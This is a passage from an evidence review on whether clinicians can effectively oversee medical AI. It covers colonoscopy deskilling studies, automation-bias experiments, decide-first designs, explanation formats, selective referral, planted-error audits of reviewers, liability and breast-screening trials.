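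*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers during the three months before they introduced AI and the three months after. The centers then used AI on some days and not on others, and the main comparison included only examinations done without it. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterward, a relative fall of about a fifth.

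*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from a Japanese center that had AI in half of its examination rooms. The study followed the center for three years and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the center introduced AI maintained a higher detection rate when they worked without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change in their unaided work.

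*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study in which 13 endoscopists in Norway worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

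| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | High and low detectors, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies analyzed | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, half with AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
| Use of AI | On some days, off on others | In half of the rooms | For one phase, then removed |
| What counted | Adenomas | Adenomas | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
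| Detection without AI | 28.4% → 22.4% | Maintained | 28.3% → 27.2% (experienced); 31.9% → 36.3% (less experienced) |

Much of the rise in detection among the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists reflects who did the final examinations rather than learning. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in both phases (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

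### Why the results may differ

The difference between the Polish and Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists could be chance (p is about 0.07). In Poland, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the AI arrived, compared with before, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). In Norway, the odds ratio for finding a polyp was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. The intervals overlap from 0.76 to 0.89, a range that would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to between 23% and 26%. The Norwegian trial therefore doesn't exclude a modest loss, or one nearly as large as Poland's.

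The fall in detection in Poland may have had causes other than AI. The national screening program stopped at the start of 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggested that a heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving the doctors rushed or tired. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients from the waiting lists could have differed in other ways.

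The Polish endoscopists also found fewer adenomas with the AI's help than they had before it arrived (in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4%), though this difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without the AI, but so would a general loss of attention, so this pattern doesn't settle which explanation is right. The two centers with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could happen if their early results were partly luck.

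One common objection to the Polish result is weaker than it sounds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas per examination or the number of advanced adenomas. But adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which is also about a fifth, and the fall was not significant because the estimate was less precise. The number of advanced adenomas barely changed, but the study could have missed a fall of nearly half because they are so rare.

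The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it may have missed a decline in endoscopists' ability to find the smallest ones. The endoscopists also estimated the size of the polyps themselves, and such estimates vary considerably between doctors.

Alternating between work with and without AI cannot explain the Polish fall by itself, because the Japanese endoscopists alternated too. But three years is long enough for people to improve through ordinary experience, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate the AI's direct effects from skills that endoscopists gained by using it.

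Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI. It didn't improve their detection. Some found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. People who largely ignore a tool keep practicing the skill it is meant to support. It is less clear whether the Polish endoscopists relied on theirs, because the difference between their detection rates with and without AI after its introduction (25.3% and 22.4%) could be due to chance.

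With so few endoscopists, the results also depend heavily on who takes part. Three of the six experienced Norwegians got worse between the first phase and the last and three got better, with changes ranging from a fall of almost eight percentage points to a rise of 13. Sánchez treats a single before-and-after study like the Polish one as a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

### Lost skill or lapsed attention

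Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits in ways that hurt their performance when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

Experiments outside medicine show that effort can drop very quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) randomly assigned people to do reading comprehension problems with or without AI, then gave everyone problems to do alone. Those who had used AI solved 76% of these, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more of them. They had little time to lose reading skill, so reduced effort explains the difference better than lost skill does.

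To tell a temporary drop in clinicians' skill from a lasting loss, researchers need to test them soon after the AI is switched off and again much later. The Polish study can't separate the two because its days without AI came between days with it. The Japanese study has the same limitation. The Norwegian trial is better suited to finding a lasting loss, since the AI was off for the whole final phase. The experienced endoscopists did their examinations in that phase an average of about four months after those with AI, but they could have regained a lost skill in that time by practicing. The trial also had no examinations without AI during the middle phase, so it could not detect a temporary drop.

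Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. Both results are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with a small, lasting loss of skill, and the two groups worked in different hospitals and counted different things.

A drop in attention that lasts only while the AI is on could still weaken oversight, because that is when clinicians review its output. In an eye-tracking study that both the Polish and Norwegian teams cite, people's eyes traveled less far across the image when AI helped them look for polyps. If endoscopists wait for the AI to mark something, they are less likely to find what it misses.

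The Japanese data are weak evidence of a related problem. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura and colleagues reply that the numbers are small and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause of the gap. They also found no significant difference in the overall detection of advanced growths.

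### From finding polyps to judging an AI's output

Finding polyps unaided is a different task from judging an AI's output. An endoscopist can reject a harmless fold of tissue that the AI has marked without having to search for it, but has to find any polyp the AI misses, which is much closer to what detection rates measure. But h concerns only the polyps the AI misses, and skill at finding those may decline faster or more slowly than skill at finding polyps in general. None of the three studies measured that skill separately. The example takes its fall of a fifth from the Polish figure as an illustration, not an estimate.

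*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani et al., 2025) studied a task closer to review. For four weeks, people discussed news items with an AI and judged unseen ones on their own. Their unaided accuracy right after using the AI declined over the weeks. They got worse at spotting fake items but not at recognizing real ones. A reviewer with the same pattern would miss more of the AI's errors but would not wrongly override more of its correct outputs. However, the study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the decline could have had another cause, such as boredom.

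Some clinicians interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* described becoming less sharp at checking the quality of work as well as at doing it. Their accounts make the problem plausible, but they can't show how common or large it is.

### Reviewers who learn with AI

Experienced clinicians at least learned their skills before they had AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people fail to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. Lenharo describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to review an AI's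 work.

Trainee endoscopists provide a counterexample. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI was the same product that the Polish centers used. The trainees may have learned from its frequent alerts to look more carefully, but with only three people in each group, the difference could easily be due to individual ability rather than training.

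If never-skilling occurs, oversight could weaken long after a hospital has tested it. A hospital that tests its reviewers when it introduces an AI tests people who mostly learned without one. As they retire, their replacements may have a lower h from the start. The decline could also affect the whole staff at once, leaving no experienced colleague to consult.

Good results with AI could hide a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who used AI on logic puzzles did worse on their own than their assisted scores had suggested, while those who hadn't used it did slightly better than before. Participants chose whether to use AI, so this doesn't prove that AI harmed their skills, but it does show why a hospital can't judge unaided skill from assisted results.

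Some doctors think that lost skills may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. The technology improved until they could handle many complications without opening the abdomen. In a reply to the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that clinicians may be moving their effort to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

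That exception covers human review. A hospital can reasonably let a skill go if a machine performs the task reliably and nobody has to check it. But if catching the machine's errors takes the same skill, the hospital can't let the skill go and still count on its doctors to catch them. Chehade's example supports giving up a skill once better technology has made it unnecessary, but a hospital that still requires review is assuming that the skill is still needed.

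### What would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Trattner proposes a protocol for people who check claims with AI, and much of it would suit medicine. Some participants practice with AI, some without it, and others do an unrelated activity. All of them later judge new claims without AI. Trattner would separately measure how much people's performance changes when the AI is unavailable right after practice. A drop that soon fades would suggest that people were paying less attention or making less effort, while one that persists would suggest that they had lost skill.

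The trial would have to be large. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,900 unaided examinations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 24%. The trial would need more than that because examinations by the same endoscopist tend to have similar results. For the same reason, adding endoscopists would help more than adding examinations by the same few people.

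To measure the effect on oversight, researchers should also show the endoscopists recordings in which the AI missed a polyp or marked a harmless spot. Each endoscopist would first judge the recordings without the AI's output, then review that output. This would measure h and s directly and show which had changed. The researchers would need to limit the number of these tests, because each one also gives the endoscopists back some of the practice they lost by using the AI.

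## Training, explanations and other attempts to make review work

Most attempts to improve review aim to raise the holding rate, s, and a few aim to raise unaided accuracy, h. Any of them can also raise the wrong-override rate, w, so researchers have to test each one both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

### Training and warnings

Training should raise s, because a doctor who expects an AI to make mistakes has more reason to keep a right answer. But the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had learned to evaluate a language model's output critically, and its errors still misled them.

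Knowing that an AI makes mistakes may not be enough to make doctors check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain, and agreeing takes almost no effort. Training teaches doctors that some of the advice is wrong but not which advice, and it doesn't make any case quicker to check. If the AI is right 19 times out of 20, a doctor who checks everything will usually find nothing, so checking is hard to keep up when the waiting room is full.

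Even a little extra effort seems to discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favorably.

If people do weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, higher stakes should make them check more. In one experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 114 people, larger payments for right answers reduced reliance on wrong advice. Reminding doctors of their responsibility may be less effective. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) told one group of physicians that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis. This group was right in 59.6% of cases, compared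 with 59.2% for physicians who were not told this. With 24 physicians in each group, the study could have missed a difference of up to nine percentage points in either direction.

### Prompts at the moment of decision

A prompt shown while a doctor is deciding is harder to forget than a lesson from months before. Liu and Wu tested such a prompt in the same experiment. All 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed. One group received reminders of responsibility tied to these disagreements. Its final diagnoses were right in 71.7% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more than the control group's (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Another group, told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, was right in 49.6% of cases, but the difference from the control group could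 be due to chance.

The groups' initial diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the reminders must have affected what physicians did after seeing the advice. But the physicians who received reminders also changed their answers more often than the control group did, so much of the gain may have come from accepting correct advice, which lowers w, rather than from catching errors. Liu and Wu compared accuracy over all ten cases, without separating those where the AI was wrong. The other groups also saw prompts about responsibility before they settled on an answer, so the timing alone may not explain the result. Liu and Wu caution that physicians might stop noticing the reminders over time.

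*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up by Qazi and colleagues to their first trial, is designed to test a different way of prompting physicians. According to its registration, physicians with at least ten hours of training diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contain planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also get a nudge, which consists of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colored signal beside each recommendation. The signal is based on the average confidence of three language models. It is red if that average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that level but below 100%, and green if all three models are completely confident.

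Because half of the recommendations are correct, the design can reveal harm as well as benefit. A red signal on correct advice could raise w, and a green signal on wrong advice could lower s. The registration describes a plan made before enrollment, so it is not evidence that the nudge works.

The planted errors may also make the signal look more accurate than it would be in practice. Three good language models can probably recognize many mistakes that a researcher has written into a recommendation, but they would be less likely to recognize ChatGPT's own errors, since similar models may make the same ones. A nudge that succeeded in such a trial could therefore give more false reassurance in a hospital.

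### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to change the doctor's behavior directly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick, intuitive judgments. With AI, it usually means making people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This should raise s, because they have an answer to defend, and it ensures that they examine the case.

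In an early test with AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. These three forms of forcing had similar effects, so the table combines them. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

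| Found the right ingredient | AI wrong | All meals | AI right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% | 40% |
| AI with explanation | 8% | 56% | 72% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people still did much worse than those without AI on cases the AI got wrong. Since h was 49%, the holding rate was at most about 55% with forcing and 16% without it. Forcing also appears to have raised w from about 28% to 33%, which nearly canceled the gain in overall accuracy. Both groups remained far below the AI's accuracy of 75%. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice, which would make those designs harder to keep in use.

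Professionals show a weaker version of the same trade-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. On the findings that radiologists dispute least, those who decided first were right more often than the others when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%), but less often when it was right (94% versus 96%).

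These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show how forcing can lose more right answers than it adds. The AI was wrong about 6% of the time across all 33 findings. At that rate, a four-point gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong would add about 0.2 right answers per 100, while a two-point loss when it was correct would remove about 1.9. Forcing would be worthwhile only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, or if its errors did much more harm than the radiologists' own.

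Radiologists who had decided before seeing the AI's answer changed their own in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and they were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion about a disagreement.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw a language model's analysis before answering with physicians who answered first. The trial gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and criticized both. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first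 scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI was usually right, so the trial mostly measures how well physicians use good advice and is better evidence about w than about c. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%.

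The trial also found that the AI often repeated physicians' diagnoses when it saw them first. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to disregard them while it formed its own opinion. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake can't correct it and removes the disagreement that might have prompted a second look. Designers could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

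The evidence on whether deciding first improves clinicians' catch rate is mixed. Xu and colleagues found a benefit, but Schlicker and colleagues did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessment might preserve diagnostic skill, which would keep h from falling. That could be its main advantage, but an hour-long experiment can't detect it.

### Explanations that are easier to check than the case

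An explanation could raise s by exposing a flaw in the AI's reasoning, or h by pointing out something the doctor had missed. It can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and concluded that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI but may also lead them to trust its wrong recommendations.

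Vasconcelos and colleagues tested when explanations help by having people find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the exit it suggested, and others also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. The highlighting reduced reliance on wrong suggestions on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, but not on small and medium ones. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but it is easy to follow the highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall. Explanations that were easier to follow also reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than harder ones did.

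Explanations from medical AI seldom work like the colored line. A highlighted area on a chest X-ray shows where the AI found its evidence, but the doctor still has to decide whether that area looks like pneumonia, which is the original problem. This may be why the visual explanations in Jabbour's experiment made so little difference.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of a model's explanation matters. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

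| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Followed GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, but not when it is compared with a bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often in both cases. They followed correct advice slightly more often with the reasoning than with a bare diagnosis, so the reasoning may have lowered w without raising c.

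Some of the gain also came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether GPT-4 was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format.

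The result for the list of five diagnoses is the most worrying, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats, so some of the gap may be due to differences in how convincing its mistakes were.

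The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, more than three times the length of the case descriptions, and radiologists still had to interpret the images to check the explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning implies that such explanations shouldn't raise the catch rate much. A better explanation might quote the laboratory result that rules out the obvious diagnosis, because a doctor could look that up in seconds.

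### Sending people only some of the cases

A hospital can also change which cases its reviewers see, without changing the reviewers. Suppose the AI has a 1% error rate, and the invented reviewer from earlier (c = 50%, w = 5%) sees only the 50 cases in 1,000 where the AI's confidence is lowest. Suppose also that these contain six of the AI's ten errors. The reviewer corrects three of the six and wrongly changes about two of the 44 correct outputs. Total errors fall from 10 to about nine, whereas they rise to 54.5 when the reviewer sees every case.

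The benefit depends on the AI's uncertainty predicting its errors. If the 50 cases were no more error-prone than the rest, they would contain half an error on average, and review would raise the total number of errors to about 12. Even when uncertainty does predict errors, four of the AI's errors never reach a person, and the reviewer stops only 30% of all the AI's errors.

*MPD²-Router* (2026) cites a system called CoDoC, which improved accuracy and reduced workload in medical screening by choosing between an AI's reading and the normal clinical process. It also points out that a case shouldn't be referred to a clinician just because the AI is uncertain, since the clinician must also be likely to do better. That isn't guaranteed, because h is usually lower than a clinician's average accuracy. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds the option of withholding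 the AI's output from the clinician when it is unlikely to help.

General-purpose models are less suited to deciding which cases to refer than systems built for it. According to *Answer or Defer?* (2026), the confidence language models state is often too high and only weakly related to whether they are right. The colored signals in the nudge by Qazi and colleagues also depend on stated confidence, though averaging across three models may help. Referral rules can also fail when a disease is more or less common than in the data used to set them.

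Referring a case from a model to a doctor can also affect the doctor's judgment. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. They may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will judge referred cases as well as they would without an AI.

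Disagreement between a doctor and the AI can identify cases for review without relying on the AI's confidence. The doctor and the AI read each case separately, and a second doctor examines the cases where they differ. This takes more work, because a person still reads every case, and it misses mistakes that the doctor and the AI share. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 cases based on the experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, the second doctor would see 270 cases but would not see 90 of the AI's 200 errors, because the first doctor had made them too.

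### Planting errors to test reviewers

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how many airports use threat image projection to check whether screeners are paying attention. The software inserts prerecorded images of weapons or bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports the threat, and then reveals that it was a test. This measures detection during real work, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive, and makes them see threats more often.

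A hospital could do the same with wrong AI outputs on cases where it knows the answer. Evans and colleagues showed that something similar is feasible by slipping known cancers into a clinic's normal work. To measure w, the hospital would also need to score reviewers on correct outputs with confirmed answers. If it tested only wrong outputs, a doctor could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

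Measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted errors. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 planted errors could be off by 22 percentage points, and one from 100 could be off by 10. A doctor who reviews 50 outputs a day, one in 100 of them planted, would need 200 working days to see 100 planted errors, while a department of 20 such doctors would see that many in ten days. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends aggregating results for this reason, and using a large library of threats that resemble real ones. Artificial-looking images are a known problem at airports because screeners can spot a threat that doesn't blend in with the rest of the bag. Crude planted AI errors would also be too easy to spot.

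The tests have other drawbacks. They take time away from patients, and the software must withdraw every planted error before anyone acts on it. Doctors may also assume that a suspicious output is only a test, or come to distrust an AI that seems to err more often than it does. Because the tests make errors more common, reviewers might catch fewer real errors if a hospital stopped testing.

### Ranking the remedies

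Deciding first has the best evidence of raising the catch rate, because randomized experiments found that effect among both online workers and physicians. Its benefit is still uncertain, given the null result with heart sounds and the probable rise in w. It suits an AI that errs often, or one whose errors do much more harm than the doctor's. Explanations that are easy to check have the next-best evidence. The experiments were sound but used mazes, and medical explanations have not yet made checking as easy.

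Selective review ranks third. It has some support from medical screening and is the most promising option for a very accurate AI, but only if someone has tested the AI's confidence on the hospital's own patients. Prompts at moments of disagreement are supported by one encouraging trial, which had 24 physicians per group and didn't report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. Training and warnings come last because, in several experiments, people who had received them still followed wrong advice. They may still be useful for other purposes, such as teaching doctors what a system is for.

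Planted errors are mainly a way to measure review, though the feedback may also improve it. A hospital could use them before and after introducing any of the other remedies to see whether c and w have changed among its own doctors.

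## How far the evidence carries beyond the experiments

Until hospitals measure how well their own clinicians catch an AI's errors, most of the evidence will come from experiments. Using that evidence to judge human oversight in general requires two inferences, first from experiments to ordinary clinics and then from clinicians to other people who review AI.

### Why clinicians may catch fewer errors in practice

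Checking AI output takes time that many clinicians don't have. The law professor Nicholson Price told Michigan Law that clinicians "often aren't great at catching AI errors", partly for this reason. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price thinks rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. Hospitals often introduce AI tools to lighten clinicians' work, but AHRQ points out that clinicians may get that benefit only by reviewing the output less carefully.

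A long working day may also change how people respond to an AI. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analyzed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the endoscopist's schedule. Without AI, endoscopists found adenomas in about 40% of examinations, both early and late in the day. With AI, they found them in 49.9% of their first three examinations but only 39.9% of later ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that endoscopists stop responding to the AI's frequent alerts, which would be a form of under-reliance. The difference between the patterns with and without AI could be due to chance (p is about 0.06, estimated from the published intervals), but if the effect is real, an hour-long experiment would not detect it.

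AI errors are also rarer in practice than in most experiments, so clinicians would probably catch a smaller share of them.

Experiments also usually leave out the consequences of disagreeing with the AI. A participant can reject its answer with a click, while the endocrinologist who overrides the thyroid tool has to justify the decision and may be liable if the tool was right. Hughes, Iacovides and colleagues describe the related risk that responsibility in partly automated care will fall on the nearest human operator.

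Liability may make clinicians more deferential to AI in some cases and less in others. If the AI reports a possible cancer, the legally safer choice is to investigate, even if the doctor thinks it is a false alarm. If the AI reports no disease but the doctor has doubts, the safer choice is again to order another test. Fear of liability may therefore lead clinicians to catch fewer of the AI's false alarms but more of the disease it misses.

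### The argument that review is symbolic

In *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning an AI's output. They add that expecting someone to be continuously available to oversee an AI is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very heavy patient loads and little time, and may even increase risk.

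Their other reasons concern harm to groups of patients. AI can spread existing inequities on a much larger scale than a single doctor could, and a lone reviewer may not see harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The second point is easy to defend statistically. If an AI makes twice as many errors for older women from one ethnic minority, a doctor who sees a few such patients a year has almost no chance of noticing, even with care and plenty of time.

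Even the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues caught about a fifth of the AI's errors, and clinicians in some other experiments caught most of them. Calling their oversight "symbolic" therefore goes too far if it means that they catch almost nothing. But a hospital that relies on its reviewers without ever having measured their catch rate doesn't know whether it is closer to 20% or 90%, and to that extent the reassurance it takes from their review is symbolic.

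Abulibdeh and colleagues also object that current governance makes individuals responsible for failures that institutions helped to cause. Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a similar argument in *The BMJ*, describing clinicians as the final guarantors of a system's safety. They note that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but emergency departments often use unregulated, locally developed risk scores, and primary care often uses unregulated general-purpose models. So the doctor may be the main safeguard in settings where no regulator has examined the tool.

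This objection would hold even if clinicians were good reviewers. A doctor who catches 70% of an AI's errors still misses 30%. If the doctor is always held responsible for those, the developer and the hospital may have less reason to prevent them. Abulibdeh and colleagues would shift liability to the organizations that design and deploy the tools, give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and have clinicians treat AI output as one of several views in their deliberations. In the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant oversight by clinicians.

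### Good results in breast screening

Clinicians may also do better in practice than in experiments, because they can order tests and consult colleagues, and real patients are at stake. Large breast-screening programs have had good results with AI, but working out how much human review contributed to those results takes some care.

The largest randomized test is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find cancers.

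The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women after screening with AI and 1.76 after standard screening. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which rules out a 20% increase, the limit set in advance, but does not establish a reduction. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

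These results are good for patients, but they don't give a catch rate, because very different levels of oversight can produce the same outcome. Suppose the AI alone would have flagged 80.5% of the cancers, and the radiologists acted on all of those flags but caught none of the AI's misses. The program would still have found 80.5% of the cancers. If the AI alone would have flagged only 70%, the radiologists would have had to find at least 35% of the cancers it missed to reach the same total.

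The German study PRAIM recorded how radiologists responded to AI during breast cancer screening. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), included more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, which tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the AI could show an alert, but only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram to be clear. Radiologists using the AI found 17.6% more cancers than those working without it, after adjustment for differences in which mammograms they read.

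The radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%, so they were not simply deferring. Several radiologists then discussed the suspicious cases together, a kind of help from colleagues that most experiments leave out. Only 541 of the accepted alerts led to further tests, and 204 led to cancer diagnoses. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, but Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of those women had cancer, so they could not say whether the radiologists were right to reject them.

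Radiologists may have made omission errors on mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. In the group read with AI, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these mammograms, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the group read without it, they found 25 among 107,164 that the AI had also classified as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The lower rate with AI would be expected if the tag made radiologists look less closely. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those where the AI gave no verdict.

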